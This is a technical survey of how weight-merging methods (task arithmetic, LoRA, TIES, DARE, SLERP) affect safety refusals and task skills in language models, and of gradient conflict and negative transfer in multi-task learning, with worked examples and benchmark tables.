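# Interference between separately trained safety and task modules after their weights are merged

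## Safety modules, task modules and how their weights are combined

Model merging makes one neural network from several by doing arithmetic on their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It needs no further training and often no data. Developers of language models mostly use it to combine skills. For example, one group trains a model on medicine, another trains a copy of the same model on code, and someone adds the two sets of weight changes together. Developers can also add safety behaviour this way, by training a model to refuse harmful requests, saving the resulting weight changes, and adding them to a model trained separately on mathematics. The merged model sometimes solves the mathematics and still refuses harmful requests, but in other merges one of these behaviours weakens or disappears, which is called interference.

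Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, narrower dataset, and the model it starts from is the base model. A module is the set of weight changes from one fine-tuning run. A safety module comes from training the model to refuse harmful requests or otherwise handle them safely, and a task module comes from training it for a skill or domain such as mathematics, code or medicine. The base model can be a pretrained network that only continues text or a chat model that already refuses many harmful requests. If it is a chat model, a task module can damage the refusals it already had.

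The simplest way to write a module down is the task vector, which Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. If $\theta_0$ stands for the base model's weights and $\theta_t$ for the weights after fine-tuning on task $t$, then

$$\tau_t = \theta_t - \theta_0 .$$

The subtraction is done weight by weight. Adding the whole vector to the base model reproduces the fine-tuned model, and adding half of it gives weights halfway between the two. The vector can also be subtracted from the base model. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, then subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. The share of toxic text in its output fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while its perplexity on ordinary text (a measure of prediction error) rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. So a safety module can also be made by training a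 model on bad behaviour and reversing the sign of the resulting vector.

A full task vector takes as much space as the model itself. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, got round this by restricting the form of the change. Take a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. A LoRA adapter leaves $W_0$ frozen and trains two thin matrices beside it, $B$ with $d$ rows and $r$ columns and $A$ with $r$ rows and $k$ columns:

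$$W' = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA .$$

The rank $r$ is small, and the constant $\alpha$ sets the scale. With a rank of 8, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix needs 65,536 trainable numbers instead of about 16.8 million. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues reduced the storage for a fine-tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

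The product $BA$ has the same shape as $W_0$, so for merging purposes an adapter is a low-rank task vector. Each adapter's matrices have to be multiplied before the adapters are added. Adding the thin matrices first gives $(B_s + B_t)(A_s + A_t)$, which contains the cross-products $B_sA_t$ and $B_tA_s$ that neither training run produced.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, put the common merging rules into one formula. For a safety module and a task module it is

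$$\theta_{\text{merge}} = \theta_0 + \lambda_s f(\tau_s) + \lambda_t f(\tau_t),$$

where $\lambda_s$ and $\lambda_t$ are the merge coefficients and $f$ is whatever editing the rule does to a task vector before adding it. (The notation is slightly loose for rules such as TIES, described below, which edit each vector by comparing it with the other.)

All of this assumes that both training runs started from the same $\theta_0$. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) explain in *TIES-Merging* that the weights of fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model can usually be combined position by position because the copies share part of their training path. Interpolating between networks trained entirely separately can severely reduce accuracy. In practice, people often get the base wrong. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) randomly sampled 80 public LoRA adapters and found that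 only 7.5% both exactly matched their declared base model and changed its weights by more than a negligible amount. A merge that included one adapter trained on the wrong version of the Llama model lost 21.7 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 9.2 points when the audit was used. Some of the interference in the merging literature may therefore come from a faulty component.

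### Three set-ups that look alike

Papers on merging and safety describe three different experiments in much the same terms, and a result from one may not hold for the others.

In fully independent training, the safety module and the task module start from the same base model and are not combined until the merge. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2024) uses this design. Its task module is the weight difference between Llama-3-8B and an expert model for medicine or finance, and its safety module is the weight difference between Llama-3-8B and its chat version. The unweighted sum of the base and both differences matched the chat model on safety benchmarks and lost little in medicine or finance. With a mathematics expert from the Qwen-2.5 family, the same method damaged both safety and mathematics. The safety module is impure because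 it includes everything the chat model learned about following instructions, not only its refusals.

Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) controlled training more tightly in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, fine-tuning two copies of a small chat model, Gemma-3-1B-IT, with identical hyperparameters. One copy learned to refuse jailbreak prompts, which are disguised harmful requests, and the other learned to grade how harmful a medical prompt is.

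A second design puts the safety training last. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) took finished reasoning models of 7 to 14 billion weights and trained a LoRA adapter on harmful questions paired with refusals. The models became about as safe as they did under full fine-tuning and kept most of their reasoning skill. An adapter of rank 1 was enough, which suggests that refusal may take only a small change to the weights. But the adapter was trained on weights that already contained the reasoning skill, so it could adjust to them. A safety module trained on the original base model cannot adjust in this way, and the experiment does not show that it would still work after being added to a reasoning module. Xue and Mirzasoleiman also found that LoRA lost its advantage over full fine-tuning when they applied the same safety training to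 an instruction-tuned model with no special reasoning training.

The remaining design averages a fine-tuned model back towards its aligned starting point. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, fine-tuned chat models on reasoning, medical, coding and tool-use data, which made them less safe, and then interpolated:

$$\theta_{\text{merge}} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_0 + \lambda\,\theta_t .$$

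Substituting $\theta_t = \theta_0 + \tau_t$ turns the right-hand side into $\theta_0 + \lambda\tau_t$. This merge scales down the task module, which is its only module, and the safety comes from the base model. Farn and colleagues often reduced harmful answers to nearly the original chat model's level while keeping the task gain. Their result is useful for judging the size of the coefficient $\lambda_t$, but it is weak evidence about whether a separate safety module would still work when merged into the same weights.

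All three differ from joint training, where one model learns from both datasets at once and the two tasks' gradients can oppose each other (gradient conflict).

### The merging rules on three weights

A toy model with three weights shows how the main rules differ. Suppose safety training changed the weights by $(0.8, -0.3, 0.1)$ and task training changed them by $(-0.2, 0.5, 0.1)$. The changes have opposite signs for the first two weights and the same sign for the third.

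Linear averaging takes the mean of the two fine-tuned models. Because both contain the same base, this equals the base plus half of each task vector, and the merged change is $(0.3, 0.1, 0.1)$. In the first weight, halving cuts the safety change from 0.8 to 0.4, and half of the opposing task change removes another 0.1. Only this second loss comes from conflict between the modules. Halving happens in any average of two models, and the reduction grows with each model added.

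Task arithmetic adds the vectors without halving them, and the developer chooses the coefficient that scales them. With both coefficients at 1, the example gives $(0.6, 0.2, 0.2)$. This removes the dilution but not the cancellation, and it moves the third weight twice as far as either training run did. Ilharco and colleagues therefore choose the coefficient by testing candidates on held-out data. They mostly used one coefficient for all vectors, but *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) gives each vector its own real-valued coefficient, which lets a developer increase the safety module's coefficient without increasing the task module's.

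The coefficient can greatly affect accuracy. When Aharon and colleagues added four sound adapters to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at full strength, its GSM8K accuracy fell from 70.7% to 60.3%, but at a coefficient of 0.5 it was 70.5%. The same change of coefficient raised accuracy on the coding test HumanEval from 44.5% to 56.1%, still below the unmerged model's 62.8%. None of the four adapters clearly improved GSM8K by itself, so part of the recovery comes from the merge changing the model less.

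SLERP, short for spherical linear interpolation, replaces the straight line between two models with an arc. It normally works on the full weights and not on the task vectors. With $\varphi$ as the angle between the weight vectors $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$, and $t$ as the position along the arc from 0 to 1, the formula in *Querit-Reranker* (2026) comes to

$$\theta_{\text{merge}} = \frac{\theta_a \sin[(1-t)\varphi] + \theta_b \sin[t\varphi]}{\sin\varphi} .$$

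SLERP merges two models at a time, so adding a third requires another round. When the angle between the models is small, its sine is almost equal to the angle itself, so the models' multipliers are approximately $1-t$ and $t$, as in linear averaging. Fine-tuned copies of the same base model are often separated by such small angles. In the merges of Choudhary and colleagues, the cosine similarity to the base was above 0.99987 in every layer, an angle of less than one degree, and SLERP and averaging produced practically the same model.

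*Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors* found that SLERP merges scored about 10% lower on safety than merges made with its own rule. The paper attributes this to interference from interpolating all the parameters. A simpler explanation may be that SLERP gave the safety vector less weight. An equal SLERP merge of two close models keeps about half of each vector, whereas the paper's rule added both vectors in full.

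TIES deals with sign disagreements directly. Yadav and colleagues apply it in these steps:

1. Trim each task vector. Keep a set share of its largest changes by absolute size and set the rest to zero.
2. Elect a sign for each weight by adding up the changes that remain and taking the sign of the sum.
3. Average, for each weight, only the changes that have the elected sign, leaving zeros out of the count.
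4. Multiply the result by a coefficient $\lambda$ and add it to the base.

Suppose TIES keeps each module's two largest changes. Trimming leaves $(0.8, -0.3, 0)$ for safety and $(-0.2, 0.5, 0)$ for the task. The changes to the first two weights sum to 0.6 and 0.2, so TIES chooses a positive sign for both. Only safety's 0.8 in the first weight and the task's 0.5 in the second have that sign, so with $\lambda = 1$ the merged change is $(0.8, 0.5, 0)$.

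Compared with averaging, each module now keeps its main change at full size but loses its smaller contested change completely. The third weight, the only one on which the modules agreed, returns to the base value because both changes to it were small.

With two modules, step 3 always keeps the larger of two conflicting changes, because their sum takes the sign of the larger one and only that change is left to average. The two-model version of TIES in *SimMerge* (2026) skips the election and keeps the larger entry. A module whose changes are larger throughout will therefore decide most of the contested weights, whether or not those weights matter much to its behaviour. The refusal module of Choudhary and colleagues had changes four to five times as large per layer as the grading module's, and it set the sign in 73.5% of the conflicts. With three or more modules, several small changes may outweigh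 a large one.

The argument for trimming is that most changes are redundant. Yadav and colleagues found that keeping only the largest 20% of changes barely affected performance on eleven tasks. With coefficients tuned on validation data, TIES averaged 76.9 for the text model T5-large, compared with 73.3 for task arithmetic. Separately fine-tuned models averaged 88.8, so most of the loss from merging remained.

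DARE also thins the task vectors, but at random. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, set each change to zero with probability $p$ and divide the survivors by $1-p$. At $p = 0.9$ nine changes in ten disappear and the remaining one grows tenfold. On average, then, a change $\delta$ contributes

$$p \cdot 0 + (1-p)\cdot\frac{\delta}{1-p} = \delta ,$$

and the expected output of a linear layer stays the same. After the thinning, another rule does the actual merging. Yu and colleagues could remove 90% of the changes from fine-tuned language models, sometimes 99%, with little loss. The rescaling is essential. When *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) left it out at $p = 0.9$, in a merge of four modules for a small decision-making model, only 22% of the modules' gains survived on average.

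In the toy model with $p = 0.5$, a lucky draw keeps the first safety change and the last two task changes. Doubling them gives $(1.6, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 1.0, 0.2)$, and averaging gives $(0.8, 0.5, 0.1)$, which is better than the TIES result. An unlucky draw keeps only the first change of each module, so the average after doubling is $(0.6, 0, 0)$, which loses the task's main change. The mean over all draws is $(0.3, 0.1, 0.1)$, exactly the plain average.

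So DARE followed by averaging or addition does not, in expectation, remove opposition between modules. It can help only through the sparsity of a particular draw. Aharon and colleagues' results look consistent with this, since DARE left GSM8K accuracy at 62.2%, close to the full-strength sum's 60.3%.

Yu and colleagues also report that DARE fails when the weight changes are large, as they are after continued pretraining on a big corpus. In *Arcee's MergeKit*, a paper on a widely used merging library, Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2024) combined a Llama-2 chat model with Meditron-7B, a medical model that had gone through such pretraining. On one medical exam set, linear averaging scored 36.65%, SLERP 36.91%, TIES 32.27% and DARE with TIES 27.56%. Goddard and colleagues did not test safety. All of these rules treat a safety module like any other module, although later rules made for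 safety do not.

### What counts as preserving both behaviours

A merge should be judged against what each module achieved alone, and retention expresses this as a fraction. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates*, define it for a pair of modules. Let $U_i$ be a score for behaviour $i$ on which higher is better. The retention of module $i$ after a merge with module $j$ is

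$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{U_i(\text{merged model}) - U_i(\text{base})}{U_i(\text{base with module } i) - U_i(\text{base})} .$$

A value of 1 means the whole gain survived, 0 means none of it did, and a negative value means the merged model is worse than the base. The arrow matters because the harm can be one-sided. For example, a safety module may destroy a mathematics module's gain while losing little of its own.

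The scores that Choudhary and colleagues report, all in per cent, show how lopsided this can be.

| Model | Harm grading accuracy | Jailbreak prompts refused | Benign prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Grading module alone | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Refusal module alone | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Linear average | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |

The linear average retains $(81.1 - 28.7)/(88.0 - 28.7)$, or 88%, of refusal and $(12.7 - 0.3)/(77.0 - 0.3)$, or 16%, of grading. Under TIES the figures are 90% and less than 1%. The average retention under TIES is still about 45%, which could be mistaken for partial success even though the model has lost essentially all of its grading ability. *CT-Merging* (2026) raises the same objection to average accuracy in merging benchmarks. Tang and colleagues therefore report the worst retention alongside the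 mean, and for a safety module the worst value is usually the one to look at first.

Retention is stricter than the normalised accuracy common in earlier work, which divides the merged model's accuracy by the fine-tuned model's without first subtracting the base model's accuracy from each. One of Ilharco and colleagues' image models averaged 64.8% accuracy before fine-tuning and 94.0% after. A merge that preserved none of this gain would have a normalised accuracy of about 0.69 but a retention of zero.

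The stricter measure divides by the module's gain, so it is meaningless if the module never improved anything. This problem arises with public adapters. Aharon and colleagues tested six combinations of adapter and benchmark without merging, and only one showed a clear improvement, of one point. Tang and colleagues set a small minimum for the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but this does not make the result informative. Merging experiments therefore have to report how each module performs on its own.

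The usual safety score is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully. Because a lower rate is better, retention has to be calculated from one minus the rate. The rate also depends on which requests are tested. Farn and colleagues asked for harmful content directly and left out jailbreaks, so a good result on their test is weak evidence of safety against disguised requests.

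A model that refuses everything would have an attack success rate of zero, but it would be useless. On the jailbreak test in the table, it would refuse 100% of prompts, a retention of 120%, which is better than the safety module itself. Ma and colleagues warn that a merge can accidentally produce a similar model, which looks safe because it has lost its abilities and refuses every prompt.

Measuring task skill exposes that model at once, but it misses a milder version of the same failure. A merged model may solve every mathematics problem and still refuse to explain how to kill a Python process, which is a harmless request about stopping a computer program. *XSTest* (2023), a test suite for such cases, traces them to oversensitivity to particular words. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses:

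$$\text{over-refusal} = \frac{\text{number of harmless requests refused}}{\text{number of harmless requests asked}} .$$

The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), for example, computes it from only the 250 safe prompts among XSTest's 450.

Measuring over-refusal does not remove the need for a task score either. A merged model that produces gibberish answers no harmful requests and refuses no harmless ones, so it does well on both safety measures and fails only on the task. All three measures are needed because each misses a kind of failure that another detects.

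Across the models in *SSP-Bench* (2026), those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.836. The Qwen 3.5 models scored 98 to 99% on safety but answered only 78 to 84% of the harmless borderline questions. Some over-refusal after a merge may therefore come from the safety module rather than the merging. In the table, the refusal module alone refused 26.2% of benign prompts and the linear average refused 19.0%, compared with 7.1% for the base model, so this merge reduced the over-refusal that the module introduced.

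Some safety measures are more reliable than others. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), two automatic judges agreed almost perfectly on over-refusal (correlation 0.990) but much less on harmful compliance in borderline answers (0.356). To deal with this kind of disagreement, Ma and colleagues count an attack as successful only if two judges both label the answer unsafe, though this misses some real successes. Over-refusal scores can depend on the choice of prompts, since a model that looks well calibrated on one set of harmless prompts may refuse heavily on another. If two merging papers use different judges, a difference of a few points in attack success rate is probably not worth interpreting.

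## Negative transfer and gradient conflict in multi-task learning

Multi-task learning trains one network on several tasks at once, usually by minimising a weighted sum of the tasks' losses, which measure the network's error on each task. The tasks share most or all of the weights, and each may have its own small output layer. Sharing often helps, especially when a task has little data. Negative transfer occurs when sharing makes the network perform worse on a task than if it had learned that task alone.

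The usual explanation for negative transfer is gradient conflict, in which the tasks pull the shared weights in opposing directions. Gradient conflict is also the obvious first guess for why a merge failed. Researchers have tested this explanation on jointly trained networks for several years, and the evidence for it is weaker than one would expect from its popularity.

### Transfer gain

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ForkMerge*, study a network that learns a target task with help from an auxiliary task. Training minimises the target loss plus $\lambda$ times the auxiliary loss. If $P$ is performance on the target task, the transfer gain is

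$$TG(\lambda) = P(\theta_{\text{joint}}(\lambda)) - P(\theta_{\text{alone}}) .$$

A negative gain at the chosen $\lambda$ is weak negative transfer. It is strong negative transfer if the gain is negative at every positive $\lambda$ ($\max_{\lambda>0} TG(\lambda) < 0$).

Suppose a model scores 80% on the target task when trained alone, 77% with $\lambda = 1$, and 82% with $\lambda = 0.2$. The drop to 77% is negative transfer, but reweighting removes it. If the score instead rose towards 80% as $\lambda$ shrank but never exceeded it, the developer's best option would be to drop the auxiliary task.

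Transfer gain compares a model with its single-task counterpart, while retention compares it with the base model. If a module alone gains $G$ over the base and has a transfer gain of $TG$ after a merge, its retention is $1 + TG/G$.

Negative transfer also occurs in language models that share every weight across tasks. Mueller, Andrews and Dredze (*Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?*, 2022) fine-tuned the language model T5 on a set of language-understanding tasks, separately and together. Joint training lowered accuracy on MNLI, a large dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, from 80.6% to 79.0%. The same training raised accuracy on RTE, a much smaller dataset of the same kind, from 59.3% to 68.5%.

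Jiang and colleagues use "negative transfer" more loosely when they cite GPT-4 as an example. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people prefer, lowered GPT-4's scores on nearly half of its multiple-choice exams. This usage is looser because that training came after pretraining, not alongside it.

### Conflict over one small step

A task's gradient is the vector of rates at which its loss rises as each weight increases. Training moves the weights against it. Two gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ conflict when the cosine of the angle between them is negative:

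$$\cos\phi = \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\|g_1\|\,\|g_2\|} < 0 .$$

If training moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta - \alpha d$, and the step size $\alpha$ is small, then the loss of task 1 changes by approximately

$$L_1(\theta - \alpha d) - L_1(\theta) \approx -\alpha\, g_1 \cdot d .$$

A step for task 2 alone has $d = g_2$. When the gradients conflict, $g_1 \cdot g_2$ is negative, so one sufficiently small step raises the loss of task 1. This is the entire argument for treating conflict as a sign of harm.

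Joint training, however, steps along the sum of the gradients. With $d = g_1 + g_2$, the first loss changes by about $-\alpha(\|g_1\|^2 + g_1 \cdot g_2)$. Task 1 now gets worse only if the gradients conflict and $\|g_2\|\,|\cos\phi|$ exceeds $\|g_1\|$, which requires $g_2$ to be longer than $g_1$. Two gradients of equal length can slow each other down, or cancel completely if they point in exactly opposite directions, but a small step along their sum does not raise either loss.

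*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the best-known remedy for gradient conflict, states that conflicting gradients "are not detrimental on their own". It attributes the harm to a combination of conflict, a large difference in gradient size and high curvature, which it calls the "tragic triad". Curvature matters because training steps have a finite size. Where the loss surface bends sharply upwards, a step helps the dominant task less than the gradient predicts and hurts the other task more. Later discussions often mention conflict without the other two conditions.

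### Choosing a shared direction

The remedy of Yu and colleagues is PCGrad, short for projecting conflicting gradients. When two gradients conflict, PCGrad removes from each the part that opposes the other:

$$g_1' = g_1 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\|g_2\|^2}\, g_2 ,$$

and likewise for $g_2'$, using the original $g_1$. Gradients that do not conflict stay as they are.

Take a model with two weights, $g_1 = (1, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-3, 3)$. Their dot product is $-3$ and their cosine is about $-0.71$. The plain sum is $(-2, 3)$, which moves the first weight the wrong way for task 1. For PCGrad,

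$$g_1' = (1,0) + \tfrac{3}{18}(-3,3) = (0.5, 0.5), \qquad g_2' = (-3,3) + 3\,(1,0) = (0,3),$$

and the sum is $(0.5, 3.5)$. Both losses now fall.

MGDA, the multiple gradient descent algorithm, takes a different route. Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, adapted it to deep networks. It considers every weighted average of the gradients, with weights that are non-negative and sum to one, and picks the shortest. For two tasks the weight on $g_1$ is

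$$\hat\alpha = \frac{(g_2 - g_1)\cdot g_2}{\|g_1 - g_2\|^2},$$

clipped to lie between 0 and 1. In the example it is $21/25 = 0.84$, and the direction is $(0.36, 0.48)$. With a step size of 0.01, the three methods change the losses as follows, to first order.

| Method | Direction | Change in loss 1 | Change in loss 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (−2, 3) | +0.020 | −0.150 |
| PCGrad | (0.5, 3.5) | −0.005 | −0.090 |
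| MGDA | (0.36, 0.48) | −0.0036 | −0.0036 |

MGDA treats the two tasks equally here, but its step is very short. PCGrad protects task 1 but lowers the total loss by 0.095, compared with 0.13 for the plain sum. Whether protecting the weaker task justifies the smaller reduction in total loss depends on what the developer wants.

If the shortest average of the task gradients is zero, no direction improves every task to first order, and MGDA stops. Such a point may be Pareto optimal, meaning no other setting of the weights improves one task without worsening another. The Pareto front is the set of all Pareto optimal points. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, object that MGDA and PCGrad may stop anywhere on the front, even where one task does very poorly. Their method, CAGrad, finds the direction that most helps the worst-off task among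 those within a distance $c\|g_0\|$ of the average gradient $g_0$. Setting $c = 0$ gives ordinary gradient descent, and a very large $c$ gives MGDA. For $c$ below 1, CAGrad provably converges to a stationary point of the average loss.

CAGrad's limit on distance from $g_0$ can prevent it from helping every task. In the example, $g_0 = (-1, 1.5)$ has length 1.80. Any update that helps task 1 has a positive first component, so it lies more than 1 unit from $g_0$. At $c = 0.5$, CAGrad can move only 0.90 units, so task 1 still loses slightly. At $c = 0.6$, it can move 1.08 units, which is enough to help task 1.

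Yu and colleagues prove two guarantees for PCGrad that require different step sizes. Let $L$ bound how fast the gradient can change from place to place. The proof that PCGrad converges for two convex (bowl-shaped) losses requires a step size of at most $1/L$. The proof that one PCGrad step beats one ordinary step requires a step size of at least $2/(\ell - \xi L)$, where $\ell \le L$ measures curvature and $\xi \ge 0$ depends on the two gradients. That is never below $2/L$, so no step size satisfies both conditions. These are only sufficient conditions, so PCGrad may well help outside them, and Yu and colleagues reported improvements of more than 30 percentage points in multi-task reinforcement learning. But the theory does not show that removing conflict is generally a good idea.

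### Does conflict cause negative transfer?

Jiang and colleagues tested the link between gradient conflict and negative transfer with a small image network and DomainNet, a dataset of images in several styles. They used paintings as one target task and quick sketches as another, with the remaining styles mixed together as the auxiliary task. For each measurement, they started from the same half-trained network, took a single joint step at some $\lambda$, and recorded both the gradient cosine and the transfer gain on validation images. The two were not strongly correlated. In some cases, negative transfer was worse when the gradients agreed closely.

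Weight decay shows how gradients can conflict without causing negative transfer, which is a drop in performance on unseen examples. It is a standard penalty that pulls every weight towards zero, and it can be treated as an auxiliary task with its own gradient. That gradient can oppose the target task's gradient and so raise the training loss, yet practitioners use weight decay because it reduces overfitting and improves results on new data. Jiang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they replaced the auxiliary images with this penalty.

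Distribution shift, the mismatch between a model's training data and the data it is later used on, tracked negative transfer better. Jiang and colleagues estimated it from the trained model's uncertainty on the target's test images. For paintings, a small amount of auxiliary data reduced the mismatch and produced a positive transfer gain, but too much reversed both effects. For sketches, the mismatch grew with every increase in $\lambda$ and the gain stayed negative, a case of strong negative transfer. This evidence is only suggestive. It covers two targets in one dataset, and a model's confidence is an imperfect measure of the distance between datasets because models can be confidently wrong.

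The remedy in *ForkMerge* happens to use merging. It copies the network, trains one copy on the target alone and the other on both tasks, and after a fixed number of steps searches for the weighted average of the two copies that does best on validation data. Both copies then restart from that average. For a single gradient step this is identical to tuning $\lambda$, because

$$\theta - \eta(g_{\text{tgt}} + \lambda g_{\text{aux}}) = (1-\lambda)\,(\theta - \eta g_{\text{tgt}}) + \lambda\,\bigl(\theta - \eta(g_{\text{tgt}} + g_{\text{aux}})\bigr),$$

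where $\eta$ is the step size. Over many steps the copies drift apart and the equality no longer holds exactly. The frequent restarts limit the drift.

One-step measurements could miss effects that build up over a whole training run. Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024) followed complete runs in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?* For three target tasks from the image dataset CIFAR-100, they trained networks with many random sets of companion tasks, in groups of 2, 5, 10 and 20. They measured how closely the target task's gradient agreed with the joint gradient.

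Lower agreement was associated with a worse training path. The networks reached sharper regions of the loss surface, where small changes in the weights raise the loss more, and the gradients varied more between examples. But test accuracy had almost no correlation with agreement. On the task of distinguishing kinds of fish, the companion set with the least agreement gave the best test accuracy.

Agreement on this measure falls as tasks are added, even if none of them oppose each other, because the target's own gradient makes up a smaller share of the joint gradient. If the task gradients have equal length and are at right angles, the cosine is $1/\sqrt{k}$ for $k$ tasks, or 0.71 for two and 0.22 for twenty. Some of what the study records as conflict may therefore be dilution. That possibility weakens the finding about training paths more than the one about accuracy, because dilution did not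 predict accuracy either.

Mueller, Dredze and Andrews also compared joint and separate training at equal training loss. Differences in test accuracy appeared within a few epochs (passes through the data), long before training converged. If gradient conflict did harm by stopping the optimiser short of a good solution, those differences should appear late. In one comparison, they added clothing images with scrambled labels to the training of an ordinary clothing classifier. Test accuracy fell, although joint training did as well as separate training, or better, on measures of sharpness and gradient variation. They conclude that nobody can yet predict transfer from the optimisation path. The networks were mostly small image classifiers, so the result may not carry over in detail to large language models. Still, a claim that conflict explains negative transfer in those models needs evidence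 from test performance, not just a negative cosine between gradients.

### The dispute over fixed task weights

If gradient conflict were the main problem, methods that remove it should beat ordinary training. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) argued in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* that these methods had not beaten properly tuned linear scalarization, which trains on a weighted sum of the task losses with weights fixed before training.

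They trained translation models from English into French and one other language (Chinese, German or Romanian), keeping the models small to make the languages compete. For each pair they trained 54 models, covering every combination of nine mixing ratios and six learning rates, and compared the best trade-offs with those of PCGrad, MGDA and several similar optimizers. For Chinese and German, the results of every specialized optimizer fell on the trade-off curve already obtained with fixed weights. In most runs the task weights these methods assigned barely changed during training, so in effect they were fixed too.

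Romanian had about 610,000 training sentences, compared with 41 million for French, so it was easy to overfit. A split of roughly 30 to 70 between the languages gave the best test results on both at once. The specialized optimizers stayed near equal weights and did significantly worse on test data, even though their training losses lay on the usual curve.

In Xin and colleagues' image experiments, fixed weights beat the specialized optimizers on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. On CelebA, which has 40 yes-or-no questions about faces, the methods performed comparably, and the learning rate mattered far more than the choice of method. In the translation experiments, a coarse search over learning rates produced six to seven times as much variation as rerunning with new random seeds, so an under-tuned baseline can easily make a new optimizer look good. Computing separate gradients also cut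 training speed from about 12 steps per second to about 5. Spending the same time on a model four times as deep improved the whole trade-off curve.

In theory, however, training with fixed loss weights can miss some Pareto-optimal models. When all losses are convex, each point on the Pareto front minimizes the weighted loss for some choice of fixed weights. Neural network losses are not convex, so the front can have dents. Suppose only three models are possible, with loss pairs $(0, 1)$, $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.6)$. The third is Pareto optimal and the only balanced one. Its weighted loss is 0.6 for any weights $w$ and $1-w$, while the better of the other two scores at most 0.5, so no fixed weights select it.

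Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, proved that fixed task weights often miss parts of the Pareto front in linear networks whose shared hidden layer is narrower than the number of tasks. With a hidden layer of width one, fixed task weights reach the whole front only if flipping signs can make all the tasks' best predictors non-negatively correlated. For random tasks, the chance of this shrinks extremely fast as tasks are added. They also tried 100,000 random weightings on three torque-prediction tasks from robotics. The solutions clustered where one or two tasks did well, while the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) found a balanced solution that none of the weightings reached.

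The two results are compatible, as Hu and colleagues say. Their proof covers only linear networks whose hidden layer has width one or one less than the number of tasks. If the shared layer is wide enough, all tasks reach their best training loss together and the front shrinks to a point. The practical question is whether a given model lacks the capacity to do all its tasks well. Xin and colleagues made their networks small and still found no gap in translation, which suggests that the dents in the front matter less in practice than in theory. But their result is empirical and may not hold for another pair of tasks.

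### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

In *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, Gama and Grassi (2025) retested both sides on harder problems. The table gives average performance relative to separately trained models, in per cent.

| Problem | Equal weights | Well-chosen fixed weights | Best specialized optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping digits, 2 tasks | −9.0 | −3.3 | −2.1 |
| Cityscapes, 3 tasks | −5.3 | +0.1 | +0.6 |
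| Molecular properties, 11 tasks | −135.7 | −53.7 | −53.6 |

Specialized optimizers clearly beat equal weights, but most of their advantage disappears when they are compared with good fixed weights. Gama and Grassi took those fixed weights from runs of the specialized optimizers, so the comparison tests whether weights need to change during training and provides little evidence about how easily a developer could find good ones. Fixed weights also gave less stable results, with one set ranging from about −50% to −95% on the molecules.

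The digits problem separates the effects of gradient conflict and gradient imbalance fairly well. The network had to classify one digit and redraw another. With equal task weights, its performance on redrawing was 16.9% worse than with separate training. It was still 15.4% worse with PCGrad, which removes conflict but does not balance the sizes of the gradients, and only 2.6% worse with CAGrad. The dominance of one task seems to have caused most of the decline.

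Gama and Grassi put more weight on conflict because the cosine between each task's gradient and the average gradient fell from about 0.7 on easy two-task problems to 0.45 on the three-task street scenes and 0.3 on the molecules. But this cosine falls as tasks are added even when their gradients are orthogonal. For orthogonal gradients of equal length, it is 0.71 with two tasks and 0.30 with eleven. The extreme negative transfer on the molecules is therefore compatible with gradients that do not oppose each other on average.

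In *AutoScale*, Yang, Ikemura and colleagues (2025) trained street-scene networks with 19 sets of fixed loss weights and looked for what the good sets shared. The best runs had gradients of similar size and losses of similar scale, which supports the emphasis on balance. Cosines between task gradients did not separate good runs from bad ones, as expected, because multiplying a loss by a constant changes the length of its gradient but not its direction. The best of 20 weightings beat separate training by 1.4% on average, while equal weights fell 10.6% short, so reweighting eliminated the negative transfer without removing any gradient conflict.

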